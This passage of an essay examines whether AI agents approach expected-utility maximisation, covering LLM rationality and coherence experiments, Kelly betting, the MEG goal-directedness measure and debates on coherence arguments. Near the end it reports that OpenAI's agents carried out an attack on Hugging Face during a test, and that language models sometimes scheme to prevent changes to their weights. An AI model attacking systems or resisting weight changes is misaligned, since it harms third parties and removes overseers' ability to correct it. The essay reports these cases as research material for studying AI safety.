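Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than that of human subjects. The economist Isaiah Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that these tasks used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

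*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated this kind of test on four models, with 100 simulations per domain and 25 decisions in each. The GPT and DeepSeek models scored above the usual human range, and the Llama and Qwen models scored roughly within it. *Revealed Rationality* cites an experiment by Wen in which giving models personas such as "biotechnology expert" made them substantially less consistent.

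Unlike most of the numbers above, Afriat's index can be used directly in a theorem. If a series of choices scores 0.997, some utility function explains all of them, provided that we ignore baskets less than 0.3% cheaper than the chosen one. The theorem applies to each series separately, so researchers should also report the lowest score.

But a high score is easy to get. A program that always spends half its budget on each good scores a perfect 1, because its purchases maximise a simple utility function, the product of the two quantities. A high score also doesn't mean that the utility is an expected utility, as the experiments in Section 2 showed. Researchers could check whether it is in the risk tasks by calculating Echenique, Imai and Saito's e from the same choices.

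### Probabilities: a case with a usable ε

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 events involving a share's next-day return. The questions covered 100 combinations of share and date. Each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the range above it, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. For each range, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from the model that pays £1 if the return falls in that range, spending 78.33p in total, and sell the model a £1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67p. The payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 3.34p.

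Under Andrews and Sarkar's tighter limit on stakes, each of the three tickets pays a third of a pound and the profit is 1.11p. In pounds, this profit equals the largest change in any one probability needed to reach the nearest coherent forecast. Here that forecast is about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, and each probability changes by about 0.011.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average guaranteed loss of 0.0021, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had one of 0.1994. The guaranteed loss for each set of forecasts equals its distance from the nearest coherent forecast, so the average loss also equals the average distance. On an average day, the nearest coherent forecast therefore changes GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities by at most about 0.2 percentage points and at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's by about 20 points.

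We can also use these figures to bound the ε of Section 6, which allows a £1 ticket on every event. This ε is between 1 and 14 times the reported figure, so its average is between 0.002 and 0.029 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.20 and 2.8 for Mistral Small 3.2. We could calculate the exact value from the full set of forecasts.

These values apply only to the 14 events. Asking about more events can only increase the guaranteed loss, and when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two shares at once, GPT-OSS-120B's average rose by a further 0.0024. The values also depend on the prompt. The incoherence almost disappeared when the prompt listed all 14 events together, and it increased when the prompt mentioned that a phone battery was at 70% or included a remark about having had coffee.

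Andrews and Sarkar calculate the loss separately for each wording. A bookmaker who could also choose the wording might win more. If a model gave an event a 40% probability after one irrelevant remark and 45% after another, the bookmaker could buy a bet on the event at the first price and sell it at the second.

Random variation between attempts explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts helped only modestly. Accuracy varied much less between models than coherence did, with the average squared error of their forecasts ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

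### Repeated bets

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) let LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, play a betting game under different rules. With fixed stakes, it went bankrupt in 0% to 15% of games, depending on the stake. Bankruptcies changed little when it could choose its stake only once, but rose when it could change the stake every round. As the rules became freer, the share of games in which it bet at all rose from 61% to 97%, while its average stake fell from $67.80 to $30.90. The main cause of bankruptcy was betting again after a loss, not placing large bets.

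These rates alone show a departure from Kelly. A bettor can empty its account only by staking everything it has left on a bet it can lose, which a Kelly bettor never does. Losing such a bet gives a return of zero, so the ε of Section 7 is at least the probability of losing in that round. A strategy with any chance of ruin in a game also has expected log wealth of minus infinity.

To calculate ε for the other rounds, we need the odds and each stake as a fraction of the money the model had at the time. The average stake in dollars isn't enough. If the odds favour the house, the Kelly stake is zero, so even a small bet deviates from it.

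In sports betting, the bettor must also estimate the probabilities. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for betting over long periods, mentions that the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because his estimates could be wrong. An experimenter should therefore ask the model for its probabilities before it bets, then compare its stakes with the Kelly stakes for those probabilities to separate bad forecasts from bad staking.

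### Noise, bias and small environments

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into squared bias, which comes from giving the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. It calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence" and examines how that share changes as models become more intelligent and tasks more complex. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

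Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error without the model being further from the ideal agent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.01 and 0.04. Variance's share rises from 25% to 80%, although the large model is both less biased and less noisy. Applying the theorems would require the two amounts separately, since noise affects β and bias affects δ. The bias would also have to be measured relative to the model's own utility function, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* measures it relative to the correct answer.

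A model that does well on single questions could still have trouble with long tasks, because the guarantee in Section 3 weakens with each event in a sequence. Almost all the preference experiments described above test one choice at a time.

In small environments, researchers can introduce the deviation themselves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) made an agent in a simple grid world act at random between 10% and 90% of the time, as in the tremble model from Section 5. The agent's goal-directedness score fell towards zero as the random share rose. The random share measures how often the agent departs from its policy, but not its regret, because a random step at the edge of a cliff loses more utility than one in an open field. Researchers can calculate the regret exactly in a world this small, but to use it in the world-model theorems of Section 9, they would have to test the agent on many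 goals instead of one.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) trained 100 agents in Taxi-v3, a simulated taxi environment. Half learned from sparse rewards, which are zero in most states, and half from rewards drawn at random across the states. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their behaviour. Both groups had trained to maximise expected reward, so an agent from either could be close to maximising expected utility. The classifier detects how simple the reward is, which ε doesn't measure.

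## What nearness to utility maximisation says about goal-directedness

A small ε shows that an agent's choices are consistent, but not that the agent is trying to achieve anything. To infer a goal, we also need to know that the nearby utility function is about outcomes in the world, and not just the agent's own movements. To predict what the agent will do in new situations, we need to know that the same function still applies there. The axioms don't guarantee either of these. Training can help, but it corrects only deviations that reduce reward in situations the agent has encountered.

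In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Whether an agent that nearly maximises utility is goal-directed matters for AI safety because a very capable goal-directed agent would probably bring about its favoured outcomes even where they differed from ours. An agent that is consistent but favours no outcomes doesn't pose that danger.

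### The pressure towards consistency

Grace argues that inconsistency tends to get corrected. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its designers or training process may favour more consistent versions. Consistent agents may also outcompete inconsistent ones.

In one of her examples, an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for fewer hours than the original $5 membership allowed. If the program cares about money and gym access but weighs them differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change, and the user has a reason to change it too. An observer could instead suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

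Grace expects such an agent to end up much as it began, but less conflicted. If it would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort, since conflicting goals undermine each other, just as two people who keep taking turns driving to different places make less progress than either would alone. She concludes that greater consistency usually makes an agent more goal-directed.

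She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can be weak. Its strength also depends on how hard it is for the agent to change. If a system has habits but nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it, although its makers could still have reasons to make it more consistent.

### Cheap mistakes and choices that never came up

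We can estimate how much selection it takes to remove a small inconsistency. Suppose each training episode gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and agents succeed about half the time. One agent makes a mistake that lowers its chance of success by 0.01 in 1% of episodes, so its average reward is 0.0001 lower than that of an agent without the mistake. A process that compares the two agents' average rewards needs about 200 million episodes from each before the gap reaches two standard errors.

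If the process could isolate the episodes in which the mistake is possible, it would need only about 20,000 of them from each agent. Training methods that assign credit to individual choices should come closer to this figure. In both cases, halving the loss from the mistake quadruples the number of episodes needed, as it did for small deviations from Kelly.

A choice that never comes up in training has no effect on reward, so the agent's behaviour there depends on how it generalises. The gym program might become more consistent about money everywhere, or it might just learn to refuse that series of offers.

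A high average reward therefore doesn't imply a small ε. The same shortfall of 0.0001 could come from a mistake that reduces utility from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of 0 in one episode in 10,000. Theorem 1 requires a bound on the largest deviation over all lotteries, including those that training rarely or never produces.

### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah argues that even an ε of zero need not indicate a goal. Consider a robot that lies on the floor and twitches according to a fixed list of random numbers. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

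U(h, a) = 1 if a is the robot's next twitch on the list, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. So it maximises this utility perfectly, although nobody would say it is pursuing a goal. The same construction works for every fixed policy, so if a utility function may depend on the whole history, "this agent maximises some utility function" doesn't rule out any behaviour.

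Shah thinks that AI systems may well become goal-directed, but that the reasons to expect this have to come from how people build and train them, since the VNM theorem alone doesn't provide any.

Grace accepts the construction but raises two objections. One is that an argument can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Few agents that resolve conflicts among their preferences will end up wanting one exact series of twitches, especially if they start out caring about money, points or clicks.

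Her other objection is that consistent-looking behaviour may come from an inconsistent mechanism. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it. Likewise, a twitching robot could have preferences that its twitches don't serve, which would give it a reason to change.

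This is a good reply to the claim that consistency has no practical effect, but it relies on facts about the agent's internal workings. The ε in Theorem 1 depends only on the agent's preferences between lotteries, so two agents with identical preferences would have the same ε even if their mechanisms were very different.

### Restricting what the utility can depend on

The claim has more content if we restrict the utility function to outcomes. Suppose a robot makes 45 choices, one between each pair of ten rooms. There are about 35 trillion possible patterns of choices but only 3.6 million rankings of the rooms, so only about one pattern in ten million fits a utility function that depends only on the room. Such a function also summarises the behaviour, since ten numbers predict 45 choices. The twitching robot's utility function needs an entry for every history, so it is as long as the list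 of twitches it is supposed to explain.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes a similar case for simple environments. It starts with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers by adding the previous two. If the program stores its answers, they should obey the same rule, so an entry of 7 after 3 and 5 must be wrong. The same idea applies to a robot that stores a value for each place it could be. If only the final room matters and moving is free, the hallway should be worth as much as the best room the robot can reach from it. A robot that gives the hallway a value of 5 when the best room is worth 3 will sometimes walk to the hallway and gain nothing.

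We can draw stronger conclusions about agents whose utility depends on resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares showed that if extra resources would let an agent achieve strictly more utility, its optimal strategy uses them. This result doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because electricity or money wouldn't help it twitch more correctly.

These restrictions don't follow from the VNM axioms, which apply to any set of prizes. We need a separate reason to think that an agent cares about rooms or resources. Training might provide one if it rewards the agent for what it achieves rather than how it acts.

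### Agreement on tests, disagreement elsewhere

Even a utility function about outcomes that predicts an agent's choices in our tests may fail to predict them in other situations. Suppose we test a trading program on lotteries over profits, and scale utility so that the worst tested profit has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. One utility function counts only profit, and another also subtracts 10,000 if the program's trades crash the exchange. If no tested lottery has more than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the expected utilities under the two functions differ by at most 0.01 on every tested lottery, but by 10,000 on a plan that is certain to crash the exchange.

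If an outcome has probability at most q in every test, two functions can agree to within δ on all the tests and still differ by δ/q on that outcome. If the outcome never appears in the tests, they can differ on it by any amount.

Rescaling doesn't help. If we set the utility of the crash to 0 instead, then under the second function every tested profit lies within 0.0001 of the top of the scale, so we would have to measure utilities to that accuracy to learn anything about profits from the tests.

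Even if the program satisfied the axioms exactly for every lottery, including those with crashes, Theorem 1 would guarantee only that some expected utility function describes all its choices, not which one. A program that ignores crashes and one that strongly avoids them can both satisfy the axioms. To tell them apart, we have to offer choices in which a crash is reasonably likely, perhaps in a simulation.

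### Scoring goals by how well they predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a measure that directly addresses the case of the twitching robot. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

To apply the measure, we first decide which variables the goal could be about, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese. For each utility function over those variables, we then consider the Boltzmann policies for every β. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, the Boltzmann policy is the most random, so it assumes as little else about the agent as possible. This is why the measure's name is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision between n options,

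MEG = highest average of [ln(probability the policy gives the agent's choice) − ln(1/n)],

where we take the highest value over all the utility functions and all β. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

In the paper's example, a mouse in a corridor has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese 0, the best β is ln 4, or about 1.39, because that policy also gets the cheese 80% of the time. (The best β always matches the agent's average utility in this way.) The average log likelihood is

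0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for coin-flipping. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Doubling the utilities halves β but leaves the score unchanged.

The table adds some cases that we can calculate in the same way.

| Behaviour | Goal considered | MEG | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse takes the cheese 80% of the time | Cheese | 0.19 | 0.69 |
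| Robot always picks room 7 out of ten | Room 7 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Robot always picks room 7 out of ten | Any of rooms 6 to 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Robot twitches without moving anything | Position of the furniture | 0 | 0 |
| Suspense-loving traveller on Section 5's two menus | Any expected utility for the trips | 0.10 | 1.39 |

The robot in the second and third rows behaves identically, but it scores lower for the broader goal because half of all random choices would also satisfy that goal. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent must reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell. When the measure searched over utility functions, the score stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this behaviour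 well.

Under MEG, whether a robot's twitching counts as goal-directed depends on which variables its goals can be about. MEG is zero for any goal about variables the robot can't affect, but a fixed series of twitches would get the maximum score if we allowed goals about the twitches. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative to restricting the variables.

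The traveller in the last row scores close to zero, so an agent can nearly satisfy the axioms without giving much evidence of a goal. Unlike the axioms, MEG specifies a set of things the goal could be about and includes a comparison with chance.

The basic score does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score when the agent does worse than chance.

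They also prove that if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it must look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting to see whether the agent achieves it.

The measure is harder to apply outside small environments. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. When a neural network represents the possible utility functions, the search may also miss the best one, so the result may be only a lower bound.

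### What the mouse wants

MEG describes behaviour only in the situations we measure. Suppose all the cheese in the corridor is yellow and the mouse always takes it. "Wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" both score 0.69. If half the trials instead offer white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other, and the mouse takes the sponge, it gets cheese in only half of all trials. The score for cheese then falls to zero, while the score for yellow things stays at 0.69.

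MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of this kind may separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. They also warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a single different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more basic problem, which is that we can always divide a goal more finely. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property, and that a score for it measures only how well a system fits the framework we use to describe it.

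Some of their cases are less troubling for MEG than they suggest. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving randomly gets it to the hole as well as anything else would. MEG gives a score of zero here, which is reasonable if we read zero as "no evidence of a goal", since the score doesn't show that the mouse is indifferent.

The example with two mice raises a more serious problem. If both are racing for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. MEG compares the mouse with policies in a fixed environment, and modelling two agents that reason about each other quickly becomes intractable.

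A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's capabilities separately, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities. A robot that can't climb stairs would therefore not score lower for staying on the ground floor.

Looking inside the agent may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so the goal has no unique signature. They concede that the choice of classifier may partly explain the result. The experiment also doesn't rule out finding goals in a network's activity rather than its weights. They recommend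 studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents.

I agree that a MEG score depends on the variables we choose, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Once we fix the variables and the situations, everyone who does the calculation should get the same score, and the resulting predictions can turn out to be wrong.

### Whether capable systems approach expected utility

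Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, expect sufficiently capable systems to come close to maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that an agent could want to run in circles for its own sake, but argues that training that scores it on later outcomes would remove that desire. He also expects small corrections to add up. Training an agent not to trade five apples for something it will later trade back for four makes one small part of it consistent, and many such parts can produce overall consistency even if no mechanism inside the agent enforces it.

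He cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, as something incoherent agents could not have managed. The attack is good evidence that agents can pursue an outcome through many steps. It is weaker evidence about ε, because an agent can be inconsistent about many things that don't interfere with the task.

John Wentworth also expects selection to push agents in this direction, with the reservation from Section 1 that the existing theorems assume too much.

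Elliott Thornley, discussed in Section 4, denies that coherence theorems support this expectation at all. *There are no coherence theorems* lists six well-known results that people might mean by the term, including the VNM theorem, Dutch book theorems and Leonard Savage's theorem, and rejects each as support. The VNM theorem, for instance, covers only what follows from the axioms, not what happens to agents that violate them. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI must act like an expected utility maximiser to avoid exploitation.

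Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that the VNM framework ignores the computation that decisions require. He thinks it describes people, animals, states and language models badly, and that a better starting point is the information-theoretic model from Section 5, which penalises agents for departing from their default behaviour. That model still contains a utility function, so adopting it wouldn't settle whether agents have goals. But it implies that a capable agent may permanently keep some deviations from utility maximisation, because the penalty for removing them would exceed the gain.

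In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon asks whether maximising expected utility is just one of several stable ways for a mind to develop. She notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. She doesn't know whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would do this, whether the models are imitating human predictions about AI, or whether they resemble utility maximisers only locally, as a sphere looks flat from close up.

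She tentatively suggests an economy as an alternative, since it can become more powerful over time while violating independence. Suppose a town will build whichever of two projects attracts more money. Ann has £6 and wants a dock, and Ben has £5 and wants a park, so the town builds the dock. Now suppose a flood is possible, and Ann spends £2 on sandbags. If the weather stays dry, Ben can outbid her remaining £4, and the town builds the park. The town's choice in dry weather has changed because a flood was possible, which independence forbids.

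A single agent might also have reasons to care about what could have happened. One contribution to *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers* argues that expected utility maximisation is a mistake, because agents that remain stable under self-reflection keep caring about possibilities that their observations have ruled out. For example, a parent with one concert ticket and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child outright, which violates independence. Once the coin has landed, the parent will hand over the ticket if they still care that both children had a chance, but would want to toss again if they ignored what might have happened.

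In the comments on Salamon's post, Steven Byrnes suggests asking instead how much an agent cares about the future. He thinks a smart agent must care about it somewhat, but could also care about following norms or being helpful. He adds that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it. Salamon replies that such an agent might do best by creating agents unlike itself. For example, someone who wanted to map just one branch of mathematics might hire researchers who love the whole subject, because they would need less supervision.

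These views differ most in what they imply about choices that training never rewarded. If consistency spreads as Yudkowsky expects, deviations should shrink in these choices too as models become more capable. They should shrink only in familiar tasks if models mostly learn separate habits. The larger models in Section 10 gave more consistent answers about kayaks and asteroids, and training is unlikely to have rewarded those answers directly. This favours Yudkowsky's view somewhat, although the models could also have picked up a consistent ranking from human writing. The experiments also measured only stated preferences, and did not test what the models would do to satisfy them.
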